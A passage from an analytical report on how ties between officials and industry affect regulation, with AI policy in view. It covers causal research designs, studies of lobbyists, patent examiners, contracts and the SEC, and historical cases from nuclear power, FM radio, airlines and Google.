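An exit can separate contacts from expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When the member leaves office, the lobbyist loses a powerful contact but knows just as much about Congress as before. Leaving out some control variables, their model is

*R*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *βP*ᵢₜ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

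*R*ᵢₜ is the logarithm of the revenue that lobbyist *i* brings in during half-year *t*, and *P*ᵢₜ is the number of the lobbyist's former bosses still in office. The term *α*ᵢ accounts for each lobbyist's fixed ability, *γ*ₜ accounts for changes that affect everyone with contacts in the same party and chamber, and *ε*ᵢₜ is chance variation. The coefficient *β* then measures the value of the contact.

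The design assumes that the revenue of the 233 lobbyists who lost a contact would otherwise have moved in line with that of similar lobbyists whose contacts stayed. That would be wrong if weak lobbyists tended to come from the offices of politicians heading for defeat, so Blanes i Vidal and colleagues checked whether revenue was already falling before the politicians left office. About half of the departing politicians retired voluntarily, which clients might have seen coming. Because the study measures revenue, it can show that clients pay for access but not that access changes laws.

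Exits from AI posts fit the design badly. Constantin reported Sriram Krishnan's departure from the White House about three weeks in advance, which gave everyone time to rush or delay decisions. Chris Fall resigned abruptly from the government's AI testing centre after three months, but Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody gave a reason. If Fall left over a policy dispute, the policy caused the exit. The design also assumes that an exit ends access, but Sacks could still phone the president two months after he left.

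A legal limit on days served doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because officials can spread out their days, which leaves the exit date open. Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he was leaving because he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported on 26 March 2026. That was about 14 months after the inauguration, and he hadn't served his 130 days consecutively, as Mitchell (2026) noted in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

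The limit is also deliberately loose. The Office of Government Ethics explained in a 2007 memo that an agency makes a good-faith estimate beforehand of how many days an official will work, and the official keeps the special status for the year even after working more than 130. An official can therefore choose to stay until a favoured policy is finished.

### Appointment announcements

An event study compares outcomes just before and just after a dated change. When the change is an appointment, researchers usually look at the share prices of companies with ties to the new official. Suppose a company's shares normally rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day the appointment is announced and the company's shares rise 3%, the abnormal return is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8%.

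The design assumes that the news surprised investors, that nothing else happened to the company that day, and that investors understood what the appointment was worth. Trump announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024, but Sacks started work around 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked President Biden's AI order. A study based on the start date would mix the effects of the two events.

Many of the companies closest to Sacks were start-ups without a share price. For listed companies, a rise in share price would show that investors expected a benefit, but that benefit could come from a contract or a tax change unrelated to safety rules.

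### Cooling-off laws

Cooling-off laws stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, or taking certain industry jobs, for a set period. US states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. They have to assume that the timing was unrelated to other causes of policy change. A corruption scandal would break that assumption if it prompted both a cooling-off law and tougher regulation.

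The laws also change who becomes an official. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* finds that after such a law, fewer new candidates run for state legislatures and incumbents are less likely to leave. Comparing officials before and after the law therefore partly compares different people. A cooling-off law for AI might have a similar effect, because an engineer at an AI company might turn down a job at the government's testing centre if she couldn't go back to industry for two years after leaving it. These laws also do nothing about ties from an official's existing investments.

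### Shuffling the names

Ordinary statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but observations of people in a network are not. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (Lee and Ogburn, 2019) gives an example with two unrelated quantities that each change steadily along a list of people. A separate coin flip decides whether each quantity rises or falls. Every dataset shows an association between the two, positive half the time and negative half the time. The average over many datasets is zero, but a researcher with only one dataset could not tell that the association is spurious.

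Lee and Ogburn found signs of this kind of dependence in the Framingham Heart Study, a medical study that covered close to a quarter of one town, including many relatives and neighbours. Washington's AI policy circle is also a single network. The false associations would average out in data from many separate networks, such as those of different countries.

A permutation test can make the false alarms less common. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes the usual version, the quadratic assignment procedure. Researchers make one table of who has ties to whom and another of who agrees with whom, and measure how closely the two match. They then shuffle the names on one table, moving each person's row and column together, and measure the match again. They repeat this thousands of times to estimate how often a match as close as the real one arises by chance. Shuffling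 names keeps the shape of the network intact, while the null model that swaps people's memberships does not.

In a small network, the test may be unable to detect an effect. Apart from their shared seats on PCAST, the five council members in the earlier example have two ties, Andreessen with Zuckerberg and Ellison with Catz. If those two pairs always agreed on policy and no other pair did, a random shuffle would still produce a perfect match one time in 15, or 6.7%, because there are 15 ways to pick two separate pairs from five people. Even perfect agreement along the ties would therefore not meet the usual 5% standard.

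Researchers also have to choose which statistic to compare across the shuffles. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) explains that the test is reliable when the statistic's distribution under chance doesn't depend on unknown features of the data. A raw regression coefficient fails this condition, but dividing it by its standard error brings it much closer to meeting it. The test still can't rule out selection, because if like-minded people form ties, the real match will be stronger than the shuffled ones even if the ties have no influence.

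### How many decisions would be enough?

The standard formula for the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates of choosing light rules. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With rates of 0.64 and 0.52, each group needs 7.84 × 0.48/0.0144, or about 260 decisions. With ten per group, a study would detect the gap less than one time in ten.

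| Gap between tied and untied officials | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 37 points (89% and 52%) | 20 |
| 20 points (72% and 52%) | 90 |
| 12 points (64% and 52%) | 260 |
| 6 points (58% and 52%) | 1,080 |

An administration makes only a few major decisions on AI safety, and they depend on one another. Twelve days after Trump dropped the May order, the White House released a version with a review of up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The administration later completed a framework for sharing models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It makes little sense to count the cancellation, the new order and the framework as three separate tests of whether ties matter.

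Decisions by the same person are also not independent. In the worked example, each official chooses light rules at a personal rate of either 80% or 40%, so extra decisions by one official mainly show which rate that official has. With ten decisions per official, a study would need about 615 decisions in each group, instead of the 260 it would need if decisions were independent. Even with unlimited decisions per official, it would need about 40 officials in each group. A large study would still only confirm that the 12-point gap exists. It would not show that the tie caused the gap, which in this example is entirely explained by selection.

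Smaller decisions are much more plentiful, but they are further from the question of safety.

| What to count | Why it helps | What it costs in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments that an agency adopts | One rule can involve hundreds of separate requests | Presidents need not invite comments on executive orders, and many comments ask for the same thing |
| Government contracts | Each goes to particular firms, so tied and untied firms can differ | Buying a company's software is not a safety rule |
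| Enforcement cases | Officials apply a rule to one firm at a time | They need binding rules, and the US has few for advanced AI at the federal level |

Studying smaller decisions can also raise the number of decisions needed to detect an effect. If a tie matters half as much for routine contracts as for major rules, the gap falls from 12 points to six, and the study needs about four times as many decisions.

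Researchers can also measure how far each major decision moved, which is more informative than recording only that Trump signed an order. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Pigman cites reports that technology companies wanted 14, and the June order set the limit at 30. The limit therefore moved 60 of the 76 days between the draft and the companies' reported position, or 79% of the way. This calculation assumes that the 90-day draft reflects what officials would have chosen without pressure, but the companies may have influenced that number too.

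## What do the best causal studies of other industries show?

Researchers studying AI policy have only a few large decisions to examine. Economists have more data in other fields. Patent examiners, for example, rule on hundreds of thousands of applications, and lobbyists regularly report what clients pay them. Most of the economists' studies find that ties to officials are worth money, but the results conflict on whether officials who later work for industry treat it leniently while in office.

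### What lobbyists' clients pay for

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues followed 1,113 former congressional staff who worked as lobbyists between 1998 and 2008. They used politicians' exits from Congress to separate the effect of lobbyists' contacts on revenue from that of their expertise. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by about 24%. Revenue had shown no clear trend before the exit and was still about 20% lower three years later.

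At the median, the loss was about $182,000 a year. The study's revenue measure for each lobbyist includes the full value of every contract they worked on, so several colleagues may share that loss.

The size of the drop depended on the politician's power. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator sat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes, and 31% for those whose senator sat on Appropriations, which handles spending. There was no detectable drop if the senator sat on neither. If clients were paying only for knowledge of how Congress works, the senator's committee should not have mattered.

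The Senate result is based on only 88 lobbyists, and it may understate the loss because some of them stopped lobbying after their senator left office.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the value of lobbyists' contacts and expertise. They assembled records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008, and counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. When a member of Congress moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists became more likely to work on defence. Lobbyists who sold only knowledge of health care would have had little reason to make that switch. The overlap between a lobbyist's work and a politician's new subjects was higher for connected pairs, by between 17% and 77% of the average overlap, depending on the controls.

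Expertise mattered too. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Politicians therefore seem more willing to listen to opponents who know a subject well. But clients paid more for connections than for expertise. A lobbyist with a relevant connection raised a contract's price by 8% to 10%, while a relevant specialist raised it by 3% to 5%.

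The weakest assumption is that a donation shows a personal connection. A lobbyist who plans to work on defence might donate to a legislator who hopes to join the defence committee, and the plan would explain both the donation and the later work. Bertrand and colleagues found similar results when they counted only pairs in which the lobbyist had donated in every earlier Congress in the data, which makes this explanation less likely. The price comparison is less secure because it does not rely on a sudden change. Clients with more at stake may hire better-connected lobbyists and pay them more.

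### Favours to a future employer

Researchers can check patent examiners' decisions one by one. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and many examiners later join those firms for higher pay. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) linked about a million US applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

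Some examiners are generous to everyone, and some firms file better applications than others. Researchers can separate these differences from favouritism because each examiner deals with many firms and each firm with many examiners. The office also assigns applications within a technical unit more or less at random, so examiners can't easily choose the strong applications from a firm they like.

Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms. The lower estimate accounts for how often each examiner grants applications and how often each firm's applications succeed. The gap is large relative to the office's overall grant rate of 63%.

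A job offer could still have followed from the grants in an innocent way. An examiner who happened to receive good applications from one firm might have approved them, formed a high opinion of the firm and applied to work there. Four further results make this explanation less convincing:

- Examiners were also lenient toward firms near the one that hired them. With the hiring firm excluded, they granted 5 points more to firms in the same postcode area.
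- The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left were lenient toward firms near their old universities, which they had attended before making any decisions. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often. If the firms had simply sent better applications, citations should have been at least as high as usual.

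The remaining weak point is that some examiners may have liked particular firms for reasons unrelated to getting a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann also point out that their results don't require an explicit deal. An examiner might only want to avoid annoying a possible employer.

Favouritism may strongly affect individual decisions and still have little effect on an agency's total output. Examiners who later joined law firms handled 7% of the applications, and only some of those came from their future employers. Even if all of them had, raising the grant rate on those applications by 8.5 percentage points would have raised the office's overall rate by only 0.6 points.

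### Government contracts before and after a hire

Emery and Faccio (2025) cover a much wider range of government in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. They traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018, and found that more than half of the firms had at least one former official from one of 187 federal agencies. They compared how often a firm won contracts from an agency before and after it hired someone who had left that agency within the past two years.

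On average, an agency signed a contract with a given firm in 2.75% of years. The table shows how many percentage points that rate rose compared with the period three or more years before the hire. The last column covers only firms that hired an official and similar firms that did not, for which the average was 5.6%. An asterisk marks a rise that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Time of contract | All firms | Matched firms |
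|---|---|---|
| Two years before the hire | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One year before | 2.1* | 1.4 |
| Year of the hire | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One year after | 2.2* | 2.5* |
| Two years after | 2.4* | 3.1* |
| Three or more years after | 2.0* | 2.1 |

In the full data, contracts had already risen by 2.1 points the year before the official arrived and by 2.2 points the year after, so almost all of the increase came before the hire. Emery and Faccio suggest that firms recruit officials when they expect to do more business with an agency, in which case the growing business leads to the hire. The data on matched firms better support a benefit after the hire, but those firms' contracts also seem to have started rising early. The early rise casts doubt on the design's assumption that firms that hired officials would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive.

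Emery and Faccio looked for signs that officials had traded contracts for jobs and found no systematic evidence of such exchanges, as they write in their ProMarket summary, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025). Firms that hired presidential appointees just after an election, when many appointees expect to lose their posts, had not won unusually many contracts beforehand. There are individual cases, such as that of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who went to prison for inflating the price of an aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer.

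The evidence on cost is stronger. A contract signed while a recently departed official held a top post at the contractor was more than twice as likely to have its price raised later, and the increases were 24% larger. This was mainly true of simple contracts, so it is hard to argue that firms hired the officials to manage unusually difficult projects.

Stricter rules can also lead firms to appoint former officials. Firms appointed about 16% to 29% more former officials from an agency in the year after its rules for them became considerably stricter, though the lower estimate is only weakly distinguishable from chance. A rise in the number of former officials at AI companies could therefore be a response to actual or expected regulation rather than a cause of lighter rules.

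### Share prices after a Treasury nomination

On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Geithner was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and knew many of the city's bankers. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that shares in financial firms with ties to him rose by about 6% more than expected after one full day of trading, and by about 12% after ten.

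"The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times" measured financial firms' ties to Timothy Geithner in three ways: whether their executives had met him in 2007 or 2008, whether their executives sat with him on non-profit boards, and whether the firms were based in New York. All three gave similar results, though the effect was weaker for location alone. When tax problems threatened his nomination as Treasury secretary in January 2009, shares in the connected firms fell, but the drop was smaller and less certain than their rise when he was nominated.

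Acemoglu and colleagues compared connected firms with others of similar size, debt and past share performance, because a capable Treasury secretary might have helped the most troubled banks regardless of whom their executives knew. Connected firms' shares still gained more. Earlier government rescues had not produced the same consistent gains for connected firms. The researchers think corruption is an implausible explanation. They also doubt that general sympathy for Wall Street explains the result, because it would have helped unconnected banks too. They favor the explanation that investors expected Geithner to seek advice from people he already knew, and to hire some of them, while the government made urgent decisions with little oversight.

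The design assumes that no other news favoured the connected firms during those ten days, a strong assumption in late November 2008. The government announced a rescue of Citigroup, a bank with close ties to Geithner's circle, two days after the leak and before the next day of trading. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Citigroup does not drive their results, but the market was reacting to many events at once. The study also doesn't show that Geithner gave the connected firms better treatment.

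Other US studies have found smaller effects. Ray Fisman and colleagues examined events that changed the prospects of former vice president Dick Cheney, such as his heart attacks, and estimated that ties to him were worth nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues reconcile the two results by arguing that personal ties matter more in a crisis, when officials have more freedom and less time.

### Officials who get tougher

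Officials who hope to leave government for industry might try to impress future employers rather than please them. A lawyer who wins hard cases against companies, for example, is a good person for companies to hire for their defence. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, using data on 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later joined private law firms.

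SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while in government. A lawyer who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% more in damages than one who joined a typical firm. That lawyer's cases were also more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and to name the chief executive as a defendant. However, lawyers headed for these firms were more lenient on a few measures if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

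The lawyers weren't assigned to careers at random, so the best ones may have won more and received better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, but these are rough measures of ability. The data also begin only after the SEC has filed a case, which is a more serious gap because a lawyer could do a firm a much bigger favour by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached that stage.

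The SEC and patent results are compatible because the SEC study mainly compares how tough lawyers were overall, while the patent study compares how the same examiner treated different firms. An official can have a reputation for rigour and still make an exception for one possible employer. Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 credit analysts at the ratings agency Moody's, as summarised by Emery and Faccio, found both patterns. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

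Former regulators may also change the firms they join. Shive and Forster (2017), which Emery and Faccio also summarize, studied 994 listed financial firms, 31% of which had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. Firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator, partly because they did more to manage risk. The weakest assumption is that the hire prompted the change, since a bank that had already decided to be more careful might have recruited a former regulator to help.

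*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traces the full careers of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% moved to it afterwards. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions under heads with private-sector experience than under other heads. They also issued more rules that added requirements, and their rules were more complicated.

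These are correlations, even though the study compares heads of the same agency and controls for changes that affect all agencies in a given year. A president who wants a more active agency may choose a different kind of person to run it. Enforcement cases can also take years, so a new head may get credit for a predecessor's work. The working paper's introduction gives a sample of roughly 500 regulators, but its data description gives 1,338, which adds to the uncertainty.

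More complicated rules aren't necessarily tougher. They can favour large firms that can afford lawyers, and they make officials who understand them more valuable to employers. By contrast, Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2022), as Duchin and Wang report, found that agencies whose staff had stronger incentives to leave for industry issued rules that were cheaper to comply with. They also found that SEC lawyers filed more cases after the government tightened the limits on their next jobs. Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that state insurance commissioners also supervised insurers more strictly where laws restricted their later employment.

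### What carries over to AI policy

Of these findings, the one that access has a market value probably applies best to AI, because it concerns lobbyists in Washington and doesn't depend on any particular industry. If AI companies pay for access to a senator, the fees they pay lobbyists who used to work for that senator should fall when the senator leaves the Senate. Lobbying forms already contain most of the data needed to test this, but the test couldn't show whether access had weakened a safety rule.

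The patent result is harder to apply to AI policy because it depends on a very large number of similar decisions. Suppose a government testing centre approved 63% of AI models, and an official who later joined a developer approved 8.5 percentage points more of that developer's models. By the formula in the previous section, a study would need about 480 decisions of each kind to detect the difference. At the pace of six new models in three months that Frazier and Rozenshtein described, the centre would take about 40 years to make those roughly 960 decisions. Export licences for AI chips are closer to patents, since each one covers a named seller and buyer, but the government keeps most applications confidential.

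The patent and SEC studies also mostly concern officials leaving government, whereas many of the best-known AI cases, such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, involve people who came from industry into government. The evidence on people entering government is thin and mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. Two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, reached different conclusions. William Gormley found that the arrival of commissioners from the industry was associated with decisions that favoured broadcasters, while Jeffrey Cohen, who followed commissioners over time, found that their background did little to explain their votes.

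Frontier AI rules also divide the industry, so a count of "pro-industry" decisions may mean little. Looser chip export controls help Nvidia, but Anthropic has urged the government to keep the controls tight. A researcher could use this disagreement, because ties to the two companies should push officials in opposite directions if such ties affect decisions.

The Geithner study examines conditions closest to those in which the White House makes AI policy. A president can issue or cancel an executive order within hours, and few people may be able to advise him. If personal ties matter most when officials have wide discretion and little time, they could matter more for these orders than for a rule that an agency must publish and defend. But that inference rests largely on one nomination during a banking panic.

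Career incentives might even favour stricter AI rules. Government staff who design safety tests gain skills that companies need only if the tests exist, much as SEC lawyers improve their job prospects by prosecuting fraud well. None of these studies covers people who expect their next job to come from a foundation or think tank, as many in the AI safety network might. Their incentives could be just as strong, but no equivalent of the patent study shows how they behave.

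## What happened when small circles governed earlier technologies?

Studies of thousands of patents or contracts can't show how a few officials handle one large decision, which is the usual situation in AI policy. Historical records are detailed but cover only a handful of decisions. In four well-documented US cases, critics suspected regulators of being too close to the companies they oversaw.

### Nuclear power, 1946–74

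Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. In 1954 it also told the agency to protect the public from the hazards of nuclear power and to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. The AEC's five commissioners therefore promoted and regulated the same industry. Contractors did most of the agency's work, and in 1969 they had about 125,000 employees, compared with the AEC's 7,200. General Electric, which sold reactors, had run the AEC's plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State.

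Oversight was just as concentrated. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled all atomic energy bills for both the House and the Senate (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). It was also the AEC's only oversight committee, and by the early 1960s it authorised the agency's whole budget. Chet Holifield, a strong advocate of nuclear power, sat on it from 1946 until he retired in 1974. Craig Hosmer, its senior Republican in the 1960s, had been a lawyer at the AEC's Los Alamos laboratory. The committee's members had far more power than those of the National Security Commission on AI, which could only give advice.

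Counting interlocks or revolving-door moves would miss most of this, because the main conflict of interest came from a law that gave one organisation both jobs.

Congress had considered separating the two roles in the 1950s. In 1956, the AEC's safety advisers had doubts about a proposed reactor in Michigan. While the agency was still reviewing the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, revealed that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners then approved the permit by three votes to one. The Joint Committee's staff studied whether to create a separate regulator and advised against it. Their main reason was that qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety role.

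The most damaging safety dispute was about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s, reactors were so large that melted fuel might break through the containment building, so the AEC had to rely on this system to prevent a disaster.

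In late 1970, researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test site in Idaho tried the emergency cooling system on a small model of a reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that engineers had used to predict that the system would work. They didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model had one cooling loop instead of two to four.

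The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first didn't even tell the Joint Committee, two of whose members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho. The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, before its own task force had finished studying the question, the AEC issued interim standards, including a maximum temperature of 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit for the metal casing around the fuel. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, because it wanted to avoid delays to more than 50 plant applications and to protect President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor, the fast breeder.

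The AEC had also been cutting research on the safety of existing reactor designs to free money for the breeder. Annual spending on that research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. After the failed tests, the head of the task force learned there was no money to rebuild the test model.

Scientists at Oak Ridge, an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) laboratory, privately doubted that the interim standards were strict enough. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) recounts that the Union of Concerned Scientists, which called for a halt to new operating licences, hadn't expected to find people inside the laboratories who shared its views. Public hearings opened in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. AEC employees made up the board that heard the evidence, according to Ford and Kendall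 (1974), two of the Union's leading critics of the agency. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because its role in promoting nuclear power conflicted with its role in regulating it. President Ford signed the law on 11 October, and the NRC and a separate energy research agency opened the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*. Regulation received 3.8% of the combined funding for civilian reactor development and regulation in 1969, and 14.0% in 1974, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Because that share nearly quadrupled before the split, public criticism and the growth of the industry may have raised the regulators' budget as much as separation did.

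The oil crisis of 1973–74 was the other reason. Nixon wanted an agency that could focus on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster, so the law appealed both to people who wanted stricter regulation and to people who wanted more reactors.

The AEC's behaviour does not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture well, because the pressure to build came largely from the government. Utilities hesitated in the 1950s, and Holifield proposed in 1956 that the AEC build six plants itself. The industry also lost some arguments. AEC safety staff opposed placing the new large reactors in cities, and companies strongly resisted the interim cooling standards, which were expected to make some plants cut their power by 2% to 8%. Walker wrote his book while employed by the NRC, which might have made him more sympathetic to the AEC, but he is blunt about the AEC's secrecy.

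The AEC's change of course under a new chairman in 1971 may not show the effect of one person, since any new chairman might have done the same. James Schlesinger replaced Glenn Seaborg that summer, and in October he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". But a federal appeals court had ruled against the AEC's handling of environmental reviews in July, and the cooling dispute was already in the news.

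The split didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted. The emergency cooling worked as designed, but operators who had misread the problem reduced its flow.

### FM radio, 1930s–1940s

FM radio, which had much less static than AM, threatened the existing AM stations. Its inventor, Edwin Armstrong, needed frequencies from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and several FCC officials had ties to the networks. Charles Jolliffe, the chief engineer, left in 1935 for the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radios, owned the NBC network and was investing heavily in television. Paul Porter, the chairman in 1945, had been a lawyer for CBS, NBC's main rival. Charles Denny, who joined the commission that year and later chaired it, left for NBC in 1947.

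The dispute was over which frequencies FM should use. In 1940 the FCC gave FM the 42–50 megahertz band, which moved television off what Time magazine called the "number one band". The decision was a defeat for RCA, television's main promoter. On 27 June 1945 the FCC moved FM to 88–108 megahertz, where it remains, and stations broadcast on both bands until January 1949, according to We Are Broadcasters (2020).

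Television Digest reported in 1946 that the decision would eventually make 400,000 to 500,000 radios obsolete. The FCC responded that owners could buy converters for about $10 each, which would have cost them up to $5 million in total. FM grew slowly afterwards, which helped AM stations. Television also got some of the vacated frequencies.

Many people have therefore suspected that RCA arranged the move. Erickson (1973) subtitled *Armstrong's Fight for FM Broadcasting* "One Man vs Big Business and Bureaucracy", but he cautioned at the start that guilt or innocence is hard to prove.

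The main evidence against this theory is that RCA opposed the move. Time listed RCA, NBC, General Electric and the radio maker Zenith among the opponents, along with a group of FM broadcasters. CBS, the radio makers Philco and Crosley, and the Blue Network, which RCA had sold in 1943, supported it. Armstrong, RCA's enemy on most questions, also opposed the move.

The commissioners' job histories don't fit an RCA plot either. Porter's former employer, CBS, got what it wanted, while Denny's future employer, NBC, did not. If Denny was already hoping for a job at NBC in 1945, his vote was unlikely to help him get it. Influence by CBS fits better, but Porter's old job is weak evidence of it, since he was one of several commissioners and CBS was one of several supporters.

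One of the experts that the move's opponents relied on most was Harold Beverage, an RCA engineer. The FCC discussed him by name in a decision that the broadcasters' trade association reprinted (NAB, 1945). His role is evidence against a reply that a defender of the capture theory could make, that RCA opposed the move only for show because losing would do it little harm.

The FCC's stated reason was interference. Its engineer, Kenneth Norton, predicted that during years of high sunspot activity, signals on the lower band would bounce off the upper atmosphere and disrupt distant stations. Outsiders couldn't fully check his work because he relied partly on classified wartime data. Television Digest (1946) reported a complaint by Zenith's president that the FCC had ignored seven distinguished scientists, including Beverage, and accepted "theories of its own employe". Zenith had also run its own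 field tests. Broadcasting (1945) reported Armstrong's complaint that the FCC had tried to refute measurements made at 75 miles by citing others made at 20 miles, and that it was withholding its own 75-mile results, which he insisted confirmed Zenith's.

Congress did not settle the argument. Clarence Lea, chair of the House committee responsible for radio, said he was reluctant to set his judgement against the FCC's on such a technical question. The FCC's dependence on one engineer's forecast is therefore at least as good an explanation as RCA's influence. An honest mistake and a favour to AM radio would both have slowed FM, so we can't tell from the outcome which it was.

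### Airlines, 1938–78

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between which states and what they could charge. It let 16 existing airlines keep their routes. By the mid-1970s, it had refused nearly 100 requests from new companies to enter the market. Existing airlines also struggled to expand. Continental sued the board after eight years of obstacles to a single route, according to the Library of Congress (2022). People also moved between the board and the airlines. Edwin Colodny, who ran Allegheny Airlines in the late 1970s, started his career as a CAB lawyer.

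In 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee held hearings on whether the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) should keep its power over fares, its power over routes, and its power to exempt agreements between airlines from antitrust law. The subcommittee concluded that Congress should limit all three. The CAB had prompted the hearings with guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter flights, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The board then set up a review committee, which also recommended deregulation.

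The airlines were divided over deregulation. *Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977), an account of Senate hearings, reports that most regional airlines opposed the bills and that their trade association wanted any change to begin with the busiest routes. United, the largest airline, supported reform, as did some outsiders such as Southwest, which flew only within Texas and so had avoided the CAB's control.

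The moderator of the forum published as *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977) described the bills before Congress as an attempt to relax controls on airlines, not to deregulate the industry. The law that President Carter signed on 24 October 1978 went further and scheduled the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed at the end of 1984.

This is the clearest of the four cases in which a close relationship between a regulator and an industry failed to protect the companies. Several other things changed in the 1970s, any of which could explain why:

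- High inflation made lower fares popular, and Presidents Ford and Carter both supported reform. John Barnum, then acting transportation secretary, wrote on FindLaw that Ford's administration was already working on a proposal when Kennedy invited him to testify in February 1975.
- Airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged much less than CAB-regulated airlines did for trips of similar length. Anyone could compare the prices.
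- Regulation had become less valuable to the airlines. Because they couldn't compete on price, they spent much of the gain from high fares on extra flights and better service.
- Ford and Carter appointed chairmen who wanted change. John Robson proposed an experiment in 1975 that would let airlines start or stop some services freely, and the economist Alfred Kahn loosened the rules further from 1977.

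The last of these suggests that the airlines' influence depended on presidents who appointed sympathetic board members, as the selection account would predict. The reform of the late 1970s shows that the ties were not strong enough to survive two presidents who disagreed with the airlines, but they may still have done harm before then.

Kennedy's position also mattered because his subcommittee belonged to the Senate Judiciary Committee, not the Commerce Committee, which normally oversaw aviation. Nobody in Congress could have done the same to the AEC in the 1960s, because the Joint Committee had sole responsibility for it.

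### Google and the Federal Trade Commission, 2011–13

In 2011, when Google had many ties to the Obama administration, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating whether the company had broken antitrust law. The Google Transparency Project's *Google's US Revolving Door* counts 258 moves by 251 people during Obama's presidency between Google or "related firms" and the federal government, national political campaigns or Congress. Only 53 of the moves were between Google and the White House. In 22 of those, an official left for Google, and in 31 someone from Google or its main outside firms joined the White House or a federal advisory board. A second dataset, built from visitor logs, counts 427 meetings between White House officials and employees of Google and related companies up to October 2015, or just over five a month, according to eWeek.

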